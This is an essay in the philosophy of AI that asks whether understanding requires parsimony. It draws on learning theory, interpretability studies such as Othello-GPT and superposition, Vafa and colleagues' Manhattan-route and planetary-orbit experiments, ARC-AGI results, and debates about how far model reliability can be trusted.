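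A simple model predicts well when its simplifying assumptions are right. If most new drugs do nothing, assuming that an untested drug does nothing keeps researchers from reading too much into a noisy trial. There is also little evidence that complex models predict reoffending better than models with a few important variables. When the assumptions are wrong, a simple model can mislead. Aspirin has known effects on the body, so a model that allows it several side effects may do better than one that allows none. Simple models of brain activity can also detect rhythms where the activity is only changing slowly.

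Some of these benefits come from human limits. Dubova and colleagues link people's preference for simple explanations to limits on their ability to produce, understand, use and communicate them. Doctors deciding whom to treat first at the scene of an accident can use a short decision tree, and a more accurate model that they couldn't follow wouldn't help them. But even for people, parsimony is an unreliable guide to what is easy to understand. One formula with a single adjustable number can trace almost any shape, including the outline of an elephant, but nobody can interpret that number.

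Climate scientists use something close to a bag of heuristics. They make forecasts by combining dozens of models from different research groups, each with its own account of how the climate works, instead of choosing one. Dubova and colleagues note that scientists have used these ensembles mainly for prediction, and they leave the question of how the ensembles contribute to understanding for future research.

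Scientists usually start with a simple model and add to it. One interesting proposal is to train a complex model first and then compress it. Several studies have found that a simple model made this way captures more than one trained directly on the data. In one project, psychologists trained a complex model on about 40 million moral decisions and used it to improve simpler theories of moral judgement. So parsimony may be worth seeking at the end of an inquiry, even if it is a poor place to start.

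Dubova and colleagues treat parsimony as a stand-in for other qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and low use of resources. This supports the bounded-mind reply up to a point, since a complex model with those qualities would be no worse for its complexity. But they are writing about tools that scientists use to understand the world, and a good tool needn't understand anything. Some of the advantages of parsimony they describe, most importantly accuracy when data are scarce, also have nothing to do with human memory.

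### Data can run out even if memory doesn't

Every learner sees a finite number of examples, so if it can choose among enough rules, some will fit the examples by luck. When 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one gets all ten right, but that person is no more likely than the others to guess the eleventh.

The Occam bound, a result in learning theory, measures this danger. Take a rule that needs L bits to state, in a language we fixed before seeing the data. Its observed error is the share of m randomly chosen examples that it gets wrong, and its true error is the share it would get wrong over all cases. With probability at least 1 − d, the true error of every rule we could state in the language exceeds its observed error by at most

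√((L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2m).

The proof starts with one rule chosen in advance. The probability that its true error exceeds its observed error by e or more is at most exp(−2me²). To cover all the rules, we divide the permitted probability of failure, d, among them and give each rule of length L a share of d × 2⁻ᴸ. These shares add up to at most d, provided that no rule's description is the beginning of another's. Setting exp(−2me²) equal to d × 2⁻ᴸ and solving for e gives the bound. A long rule gets a tiny share because so many other rules have the same length, and any of them might have fitted the data by luck.

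With d = 0.05, the largest gap between true and observed error is:

| Length of the rule | 100,000 examples | 10 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.59 | 0.06 |

If each rule gets all 100,000 examples right, the short rule will be wrong on at most about 6% of all cases. We know only that the long rule will be wrong on at most 59%, a limit too high to be of much use.

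This reason for preferring short rules applies to any learner. Thorstad makes a similar point about heuristics, which can beat more complex rules because they avoid fitting noise in the data. In those situations, he says, they can be rational "even if costs and abilities are not at issue". This is a problem for the view that only limited minds have a use for simplicity.

The best answer is in the table's last column. With a hundred times as many examples, a rule can be a hundred times as long without raising the limit on the gap, and language models are trained on a great many examples. At 16 bits a weight, Llama3-8B takes up 128 billion bits, and Meta says that it trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens. If those tokens were independent random draws, the gap would be at most about 0.05. They aren't, because the words in an article are related and many texts repeat one another,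 so the real guarantee is weaker. Still, a model's size alone is a poor reason to expect it to do much worse on new text of the kind it was trained on. The calculation doesn't support the same conclusion about a narrow subject that takes up a tiny part of the training text, such as three-digit sums, or about cases unlike any in it.

A long rule may do much better than the bound guarantees. Networks with more weights than examples often predict well, although they could fit almost any data. Dubova and colleagues illustrate this with points generated from a cubic curve. A straight line predicts badly, a cubic well, a polynomial of degree 20 badly, and one of degree 1,000 well again. Researchers call this double descent because the error falls, rises and then falls again as they add parameters.

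Much of the explanation may lie in the fitting procedure. Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. In its only training example, both inputs are 1 and the answer is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including 1 and 1, or 101 and −99. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, changes both weights equally if they start at zero, so it stops at 1 and 1. If the second input then rises to 1.1, the weights 1 and 1 predict 2.1, which is far more sensible than the −7.9 predicted by 101 and −99. Gradient descent reached the small weights without any explicit rule favouring them, an effect known as implicit regularisation.

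Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that results like double descent fit the older theory. The bound depends on how far we can compress the rule a network learns, and the number of weights only sets an upper limit on the rule's length. Wilson recommends flexible models with a soft preference for simplicity, which gives way when the data require something complex. If he is right, a huge network may generalise well because of a kind of parsimony that we miss by counting weights. Dubova and colleagues add that it is still unclear how well such models handle entirely new settings.

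Models have a reason to favour short rules when they have few examples, because short rules are more likely to hold for new cases. But a long rule that we know holds for new cases is no worse for being long.

### What Dennett's Martians miss

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines Martians with minds so powerful that they can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords. Dennett thinks they would still miss something real if they didn't see that countless other movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market, because the broker could have placed the same order from another telephone or in different words. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he connects this with compression.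 Roughly, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

A defender of the bounded-mind reply can say that the Martians can find this out by calculating what the market would have done if the broker had dialled with his other hand or sent a letter. If they did this for every alternative, they would know exactly which changes make a difference, and they wouldn't need the idea of an order to summarise them. But the alternatives are endless, so a mind that checks them one by one never finishes. Any finite mind needs a way to treat many different movements as the same order.

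However, it needn't be a short way. A clerk might recognise orders by a hundred unrelated signs, such as a form, a gesture or a familiar voice, and record every order in the same column. She would see what the Martians missed, although nobody could briefly describe how she does it.

Language models seem to group things in a similar way. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to references to it in several languages, including indirect ones such as "the coloured bridge in SF". When researchers amplified the feature, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge. When asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the method that finds such features can produce artefacts, but the amplification shows that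 this one affects the model's answers. Many different inputs activate the same feature, and the model may well need a large number of separate cues to recognise them all.

Hilary Putnam defended short explanations with an example about a peg in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975). A rigid board has a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A rigid cubical peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. The geometry explains this, since each face of the peg measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too wide for the round hole. In principle, one could also deduce the result from the positions of all the atoms in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this deduction was a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it buries the peg's shape and rigidity in irrelevant detail.

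Elliott Sober disagrees in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (1999), arguing that the deduction from atoms does explain why this peg won't go through this hole. It includes more detail than Putnam wanted, but it is still an explanation. The geometrical account covers more cases, since it applies to both wooden and steel pegs, while the atomic account tells us more about one case. Sober sees no objective reason to prefer the more unified explanation and thinks the choice depends on what we want to know.

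This helps the bounded-mind reply. If unified explanations aren't objectively better, a mind isn't defective merely because its explanations are disunified. But Sober is comparing two true explanations, each of which cites things that the outcome really depends on. Someone who has only the atomic deduction can't tell which of its countless premises mattered unless she changes some of them and calculates again. Putnam is right that she is missing the fact that the shape makes a difference and the grain of the wood doesn't. That is a fact about the peg, and it would be true even if everyone could easily remember all the atoms. A mind could know it as one general law or separately for each sort of peg.

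### The limits of large models

Beckmann and Queloz overstate their case when they say language models have no such constraints. Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that models have finite resources and cope by superposition, which means representing more features than they have independent directions for.

Suppose part of a network has two numbers to represent its features. It can keep two features separate by giving them directions at right angles. It can also fit in five, spaced 72 degrees apart, but then each active feature also registers at 31% strength in the directions on either side of it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that small networks arranged five features this way when the features were rarely active. Rarity limits the interference. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when one is active there is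 only about a 4% chance that another is too. Every extra feature still adds a little interference, so a model that stores thousands of heuristics may lose accuracy elsewhere as a result.

Models that answer in the next token are also short of time, because their fixed depth limits how often they can repeat a step. This complicates the idea that scarcity leads to parsimony. Thorstad uses human limits to justify heuristics, since more thorough methods are often impossible or too demanding for people, whereas Beckmann and Queloz use human limits to explain why people seek a few general principles. Both can be right, because a method that saves memory may not save time. Newton's laws take up very little memory, but using them to work out where Mars will be next month takes a lot of calculation. Looking up the answer in a printed table takes seconds, though the table takes up far more space.

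A language model that answers at once can store a great deal but has few steps in which to compute, so thousands of shallow rules may suit it better than a short procedure such as carrying in addition. Othello-GPT may be an example. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that near the end of a game, when few squares are empty, the network seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board. They suspected that simpler shortcuts took less computation at that stage.

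Defenders of the reply can accept all of this and say only that models have different limits from ours. Llama3-8B represents each token with a list of 4,096 numbers, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows extremely fast as the list gets longer. A few thousand neurons for addition take up little of its capacity, while nobody could consciously use thousands of separate rules. But this difference depends on how the model is working. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it gains extra steps and can refer back to earlier results, much as a person does on paper. It then has time to use a short procedure many times over, so a lack of time is no longer enough to explain its heuristics.

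### A mind that stores every fact

Suppose a mind called ARCHIVE has unlimited memory and makes no mistakes, so the problems of scarce data and crowded features don't arise. It stores every fact about every fall that ever happens, including how far the object fell and how long it took, but it never derives one fact from another. Does it understand falling?

ARCHIVE has no entry for a stone that nobody dropped, so it has no answer for how far that stone would have fallen on the Moon. ARCHIVE-PLUS stores those answers too, for every possible object, height and planet. No physical system could hold its infinite list, but we can use it to ask whether understanding requires anything beyond right answers.

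| Account of understanding | ARCHIVE | ARCHIVE-PLUS |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman: fewer facts to accept without explanation | No, since it derives no fact from another | No, for the same reason |
| Kitcher: few patterns of argument, used often | No, since it has no arguments | No, for the same reason |
| Wilkenfeld: a short representation that generates much | Bottom of the scale | Bottom of the scale |
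| Woodward: answers about what would have been different | Only by comparing falls that happened | Yes |
| Hills: constructing and adapting explanations | No | Only if looking up an explanation counts as constructing it |
| Kelp: complete and well-connected knowledge | Much knowledge, few connections | Yes, if it also stores and grasps how the facts are connected |
| Leyton-Brown and Shoham: good answers, hardly any absurd ones | Yes, for questions about actual falls | Yes |

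According to Friedman, Kitcher and Wilkenfeld, adding more entries to ARCHIVE-PLUS can't make it understand falling. Someone who accepts the bounded-mind reply has to reject this part of their theories.

Most people would probably hesitate to say that ARCHIVE-PLUS understands falling, despite its perfect answers. The fact that its entries have no effect on one another is a better reason to hesitate than the length of its list. If someone changed the entry for a two-second fall on the Moon from 3.2 metres to 32, every other entry would stay the same, and nothing in ARCHIVE-PLUS would reveal the mistake. In the world, all falls on the Moon depend on the Moon's gravity. ARCHIVE-PLUS may have an entry for this fact, but it doesn't use it to answer questions about falls.

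We can test which reason is right by adding to ARCHIVE-PLUS. Suppose we keep every entry but link them, so that changing the value for the Moon's gravity changes all the lunar falls, and a wrong entry stands out against the rest. The links make the system's description longer, but they supply what it lacked when we hesitated to say that it understood, so what it lacked can't have been brevity.

Wilkenfeld could reply that the links make most of the entries unnecessary. Someone could delete those entries and recalculate them from the formula, so the linked mind contains a short representation as well as a long one. This is true, and he already allows that a memorised multiplication table does no harm to someone who can work out the answers. But the links provide a short representation only because falling follows a formula. No formula generates the streets of an old city, so a taxi driver's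 knowledge of them can have all the right links and still be long.

Thomas Aquinas thought that God never reasons from one truth to another, because he sees effects in their causes all at once. Aquinas didn't regard this as a lack of understanding. A mind derives conclusions step by step when it can't take in everything together. But even a mind with no need to save memory or time would be missing something if it didn't see what an effect depends on.

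### Dependence without brevity

Someone can have a short description of things without grasping how they depend on one another, and the reverse is also possible. Dubova and colleagues describe a study of how LEGO set prices relate to the minimum age printed on the box. Sets for older children can appear more expensive, cheaper or no different in price, depending on whether the analysis includes things such as the number and weight of the pieces. The shortest model uses age alone. Someone who relied on it might expect the price to change if the maker printed a different age on the same box, and would be wrong because the model leaves out what the price depends on.

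Othello-GPT's moves seem to depend on the right facts about the board, even though its method isn't brief. Li and colleagues, who first trained it, altered the network's internal record of one square at a time and measured how much this lowered the probability of its preferred move. In the version trained on random legal games, the squares that mattered were the ones that made the move legal. For example, in the position that Beckmann and Queloz reproduce, the network chose C7, which was legal because it would trap a disc on D6, and the record of D6 affected the choice. The best evidence so far suggests that such a network works out its board with a large number of separate local rules. If so, its answers depend on the squares that make a move legal, without anything that Mach would have called economy.

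## Failures in new cases and judgements about the whole system

Long, piecemeal methods may often break in cases where a general rule would hold, even if their length isn't a fault in itself. PIECES, the imaginary system with five straight-line rules for falling objects, does well for the first five seconds and is badly wrong at ten. Two studies led by Keyon Vafa looked for the same weakness in networks that had passed the usual tests of their subject.

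### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. They took pick-up and drop-off points from New York's taxi records and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each network received the start, the destination and a series of compass directions, and learned to predict the next direction. The training data did not include the map. One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes through maps with distances altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

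At first sight, all three networks did very well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of places were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Almost every direction they predicted was legal at that point in the route, and a linear probe could recover the taxi's current intersection from their activity in more than 90% of cases.

Making legal moves is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

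The researchers therefore compared longer stretches of route. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different streets and are heading for the same place, the same onward routes are valid for both. The network trained on shortest routes treated the two taxis alike in only 10% of these comparisons. In the rest, it accepted an onward route for one taxi and rejected it for the other. The network trained on altered distances treated them alike in 5% of comparisons, and the one trained on random routes did so in 50%.

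They also reconstructed the map that a network's directions implied, using a method that drew real streets wherever it could and false ones only when a route left no alternative. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to routes from the true map, at the network's error rate, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan. So the network did not simply have a good map and make occasional mistakes.

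Finally, they introduced detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's chosen direction with the legal direction it rated lowest, while making sure that a way to the destination remained. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

| Routes in training | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
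| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest routes averaged about 38 directions. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about 68% of routes of that length would have no detour, and the network completed 66%. A single detour usually seems to have been enough to make it fail.

A defender of the first network could say it failed because it had never seen a taxi off the shortest route, so it had no reason to learn what to do there. That explains the failure, but a driver who knew how the streets connect would go round the block. The comparison between two taxis is also hard to excuse this way, since the best route from an intersection to the destination doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

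The networks that failed lacked a consistent record of which streets meet. They didn't fail for lack of parsimony, since a taxi driver also has to know the streets one by one. The network trained on random routes came closer to having such a record and handled most detours, although its map was still incoherent. It was larger than the first network and had far more data. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained on altered distances was just as large and did no better than the first.

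The study also tested language models, including GPT-4, on seating puzzles for three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated them as equivalent in only 21% of cases. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so this figure is weak evidence about current ones.

Later researchers have used the taxi routes as a benchmark. For instance, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trains networks to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one. This treats the incoherence as a defect of next-token training rather than a limit on what networks can learn.

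### Planets without a law of gravity

Planetary orbits follow an underlying law, unlike a street plan. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of planets' positions to predict where the planets would be next. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation. In effect, it could predict orbits as Kepler did, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned anything like Newton's laws.

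Researchers tested whether a network worked with the quantities in Newton's laws by giving it a little data about a new task and seeing how it filled in the rest. Many rules fit a small set of examples, so the rule a learner settles on reveals its inductive bias, the kinds of rule it tends to prefer. Under Newton's laws, everything about an orbit depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. A network that worked with these quantities should give similar answers for two solar systems when the quantities are similar. After training on 100 small artificial tasks of this kind, the network often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for similar ones.

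The researchers then retrained the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Using a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, they looked for the law behind the network's predictions in five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times m₁, and three of the five left out distance altogether. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

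Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had piecemeal heuristics instead of one law. This is a reasonable reading, but the five formulas are weaker evidence for it than they look. The same retrained network produced all the predictions. If its output was an irregular function that no short formula fits, the search would find a different poor approximation in each sample, even though the network never switched from one law to another.

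Force also has a drawback as a test. Dividing F by the planet's mass gives its acceleration, G m₂ / r², so the path of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's mass. A network trained only to predict paths therefore gained little from representing that mass, which it later needed to predict the force, whereas the comparison model was given the masses directly. This doesn't explain why three of the formulas left out distance, which the network could calculate from the positions it received.

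The same paper offers an explanation that fits several subjects. Training rewards a network for distinguishing situations only when that helps it predict the next token. The researchers took networks that had learned Othello and retrained them to report the board. The reported board was often wrong but still had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had kept enough information about the board to find the next move but lost some of the rest. Networks that kept more of this information also did better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more discs.

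*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a later study, accepts that Newton's forces did not emerge in the orbit network. It calls the reason unclear and looks for it in the network's inductive biases. But in 2023 Lemos and colleagues, whose work Vafa and colleagues cite, recovered Newton's law from a different kind of network trained on orbits, after modifying its design for the purpose. So a network can learn the law from orbits if its structure helps it to. These results fit Freeborn's view that a network unifies its subject only under certain conditions, but they don't show that a large enough network would never meet those conditions by itself.

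### Separating recitation from shared structure

The taxi and orbit studies evaluated networks by their behaviour. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, instead looked in the weights for a difference between narrow and widely shared mechanisms. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a network's error rises when its weights shift slightly in a given direction.

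Slightly changing the weights that store one memorised passage greatly worsens the model's predictions on that passage and has no effect on other texts, while changing weights that most texts rely on moderately worsens predictions everywhere. Suppose the loss curvature in the first direction is 100 for one text in 1,000 and zero for the others, and in the second direction is 1 for every text. The average curvatures are then 0.1 and 1. Over a large sample of text, memorisation should therefore appear as flat directions and shared structure as curved ones, even though the curvature is high when measured on a single memorised passage.

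The main test used OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public. The researchers gave it 64 tokens from that text and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens. In one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text. In image classifiers forced to memorise some wrong labels, stronger weight decay usually made this separation sharper.

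Merullo and colleagues then removed the flattest directions. The model recited far less of its training text, including passages that the researchers hadn't targeted. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. But it could still find facts in a text it was given and reason logically, and it improved on some logical tasks. The researchers infer that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialised directions in the weights rather than general-purpose mechanisms.

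For arithmetic, this fits what Nikankin and colleagues found with a different method, but curvature can't show that a mechanism is a patchwork. It measures how widely the model uses a direction across the sample, and most ordinary text contains no sums. Even a perfect, compact addition circuit would look flat if it were active only during addition. So the result shows that the weights behind arithmetic are used narrowly, whether they implement one rule for all sums or thousands of heuristics. We learn more about logical reasoning from removing such weights, because the model could still reason without them.

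### What deserves the credit

OLMo-2 has weights for reciting passages and weights it uses across many texts, and the other models discussed so far are similarly mixed. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. Their three tiers of understanding are meant to help organize this mixture.

Conceptual understanding comes first, and a model has it when it links the many forms in which a thing appears to one internal feature. The feature should respond to all those forms, be most active only for that thing, and affect what the model does. For example, one feature for eyes responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the punctuation marks that stand for eyes in typed faces, and to code that draws eyes.

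State-of-the-world understanding adds connections that hold because of how things happen to be. The concept of Marie Curie doesn't imply that she was a physicist, so the model has to learn that link. Some of these links are fixed once training ends, while others change as the model reads. Othello-GPT, for example, updates its internal representation of the board after each move.

Principled understanding requires a procedure that gives the right answers for a whole class of cases because it captures what those cases have in common. The rotation network is the main example. Under this scheme, the taxi network trained on random routes plausibly reaches the middle tier, since it tracks where the taxi is and mostly responds well when that changes. The orbit network tracks the planets' positions, but nothing in its behaviour suggests it has a principle that explains them.

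The tiers classify mechanisms, but people usually ask whether a whole model understands. We could attribute understanding to the mechanism, a claim researchers can test by ablation. But a sound mechanism can have little effect on the model's answers, as critics suspect of the syllogism circuits.

Crediting the model with understanding on one task avoids this, because the judgement then covers whatever combination of mechanisms produces the answers. This also works for Claude's two paths to 95, neither of which could find the sum alone. But someone has to specify how broad the task is. The taxi network trained on shortest routes does well if the task is finding a route without interruptions and terribly if the task is getting around Manhattan. Most people who ask whether it understands the city's streets have something like the second task in mind.

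A judgement about the whole model is the most convenient kind but the least informative. We judge people this way when we say that a doctor understands medicine, although she knows some diseases only from a textbook. This works because a person with one ability in a subject tends to have related ones, so a doctor who can explain how insulin works can probably also explain what happens without it. A language model's ability on one task is a poorer guide to its ability on the next. There may not even be a single model to judge, because some products that look like one system send different questions to different models, as Chen and colleagues point out.

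It is therefore usually best to specify which subject a model understands and over what range. We can then say that a model understands two-digit addition but not ten-digit addition, or that it has the concept of a planet but no grasp of gravity. To judge the model as a whole, we would have to decide how many subjects it must understand and how well, and I know of no principled way to do that.

### Procedures on paper and in code

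The taxi and orbit networks had to answer in one pass. A language model that writes out its steps or runs a program can follow a compact procedure that its weights don't carry out in a single pass.

Adding 478 and 256 by carrying takes three steps. First, 8 + 6 makes 14, which gives a 4 and a carried 1. Then 7 + 5 + 1 makes 13, which gives a 3 and another carried 1. Finally, 4 + 2 + 1 makes 7, so the answer is 734. A model that writes out these steps before its answer follows a general procedure, but it can use a bag of heuristics for each step because each requires only a small sum and copying a digit.

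The reliability of the result depends on how reliable each step is. If a model gets 99% of the steps right, it gets a 20-digit sum right about 82% of the time, and at 99.9% per step, about 98% of the time. The model's errors will now be slips in carrying out a correct method, which someone can find by checking the working, unlike the error of the fourth student, who is out by ten because she misjudged the size.

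All of this holds only if the model's written working affects its answer. A model might write out a correct calculation but still reach the answer by its usual shortcuts. Researchers can check by changing a carried digit in the working and seeing whether the answer changes to match. Claude explained how it added 36 and 59 after it had answered, so the explanation couldn't have helped produce the answer.

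A model can avoid even the slips by writing code. If it writes the program "(a+b)%113", a computer will give the right answer for every pair of numbers. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues note that people build navigation tools today by mapping the streets and running a search algorithm on the map. A language model with no coherent map in its weights could call such a program. After a detour, the program would only need to search again from the new location.

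The model and the program together can predict what happens if a street closes, so Woodward's account supports saying that the combination understands Manhattan, but not that the model alone does. Chen and colleagues would call the model with its tools an embedded system and judge it separately from the model. But a visitor with a good map is in much the same position, and we wouldn't say that she knows the city, even though she can find her way anywhere.

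The model still has to recognise that a question about what day it will be in 100 days calls for remainders on division by 7, choose a program that computes them, and notice the error if the program returns 9. If it does this reliably and can adapt the program to a calendar with ten-day weeks, it shows that it grasps how the problem and the procedure are connected. That is evidence of understanding, even if its own neurons would use heuristics to add the numbers without the program.

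### Finding new rules

The rotation network learned its rule during training and could not learn another one afterwards. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding. Fluid understanding would mean finding a new principle while working on a new problem, and they accept that this is typically harder for language models than for people. Critics who say that models only combine ready-made templates are referring to fluid understanding.

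The best-known test of this ability is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that blue squares fall until they land on a red one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the first version's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that each puzzle in the second version was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

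AI systems have since caught up on the first two versions of ARC-AGI. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the technology news site The Decoder described the earlier versions as effectively saturated, and attributed this largely to software built around the models. The third version consists of small video games. ARC Prize says that a player has to explore, set its own goals and learn as it goes, and that it keeps a set of games hidden to prevent memorisation.

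The results on the first two versions weaken the claim that such systems can't find new rules while they work, because the solver must work out each puzzle's rule from only a few examples. They also show why it matters which system we credit, since a model that needs extra software to solve the puzzles hasn't solved them alone.

The same question arises with the third version, where software called a harness connects the model to the games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. A score on these games therefore measures the model and its harness together.

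We can't tell from a high score what kind of mechanism finds the rules. Nobody can memorise the hidden games, but a company can train a model on many similar ones, so a rule that looks new may be a familiar one with different colours. The games also have short rules that somebody designed. A system could be excellent at finding these and still miss a regularity that nobody designed, such as the law behind a set of orbits.

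### Success and trust

People have practical reasons to care how a model gets its answers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a doctor deciding how far to trust a model's output. It argues that the concept of understanding guides such decisions, and that people who dismiss the concept soon need a substitute. Someone who insists that models only match patterns still has to distinguish patterns that track the structure of a subject from those that don't, and trust the first kind more, which is most of what people use the word "understanding" to do.

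Beckmann and Queloz argue that even broad success cannot show whether a model relies on unifying mechanisms or on many shallow heuristics. They conclude that a model's success warrants less trust than the same success in a person. Chen and colleagues make a similar point with the bar exam, which American law graduates take before they can practise. GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. In people, a high score usually goes with legal experience and an ability to handle new cases, but a model can get a high score without either.

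Passing an exam can be weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person, whether or not understanding requires parsimony. Exams are informative about people because hardly anyone can pass a broad one by memorizing thousands of special cases. As an invented example, suppose that half of the human candidates understand a subject, and that 90% of those pass, compared with 5% of the others. Then about 95% of the people who pass understand the subject. Now suppose that a model without understanding can store enough shortcuts to pass 60% of the time. If everything else is the same, a model that passes has only a 60% chance of understanding the subject.

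An obvious reply is that we can measure reliability directly, without asking whether the system understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it helped patients. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 cases drawn at random from those it will be used on, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%, whatever goes on inside it. A person who understands the subject may well make more mistakes, and it would be foolish to prefer her answers just because we like her method.

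This reply is right about familiar cases, but the guarantee holds only if the cases in use resemble those in the test. The taxi network trained on shortest routes would have passed any test of ordinary journeys, with 99% of its routes valid, but it failed every journey once half the steps were detours. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) describes a similar problem in medicine. Systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays learned shortcuts, such as hospital tags and the word "portable" on the image, that a test at the same hospital wouldn't reveal.

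Lukas also compared simple and complex models on records of intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2019. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network scored 0.954 on data like its training data and 0.760 on later data. A simple formula using measurements chosen by experts scored 0.733 at first and between 0.716 and 0.739 on later data. Lukas takes this as a reason to prefer simple models when conditions change.

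The same figures partly support the opposite view, since the neural network was still slightly better than the formula on the later patients. But a hospital that relied on the network's reported score of 0.954 would have been badly misled, whereas the formula performed about as well as reported. Some of the network's drop may be due to ordinary overfitting rather than changes in medicine. Lukas accepts that complex models do better where the rules stay fixed, as in games and protein folding, so his argument is about particular conditions, not complexity in general.

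Someone who relies on measured reliability can respond by deliberately testing unfamiliar cases, as Vafa and colleagues did with detours. This is good practice and would have exposed the taxi network's failure, but it only covers changes that testers think of. A hospital can't list every way its patients, equipment and treatments will differ in five years, so it needs another reason to expect the model to keep working through the changes it doesn't foresee. Evidence that the model's answers depend on the state of the patient's lungs and not on the label of the X-ray machine would provide one, whether the model used one mechanism or a thousand to assess the lungs.
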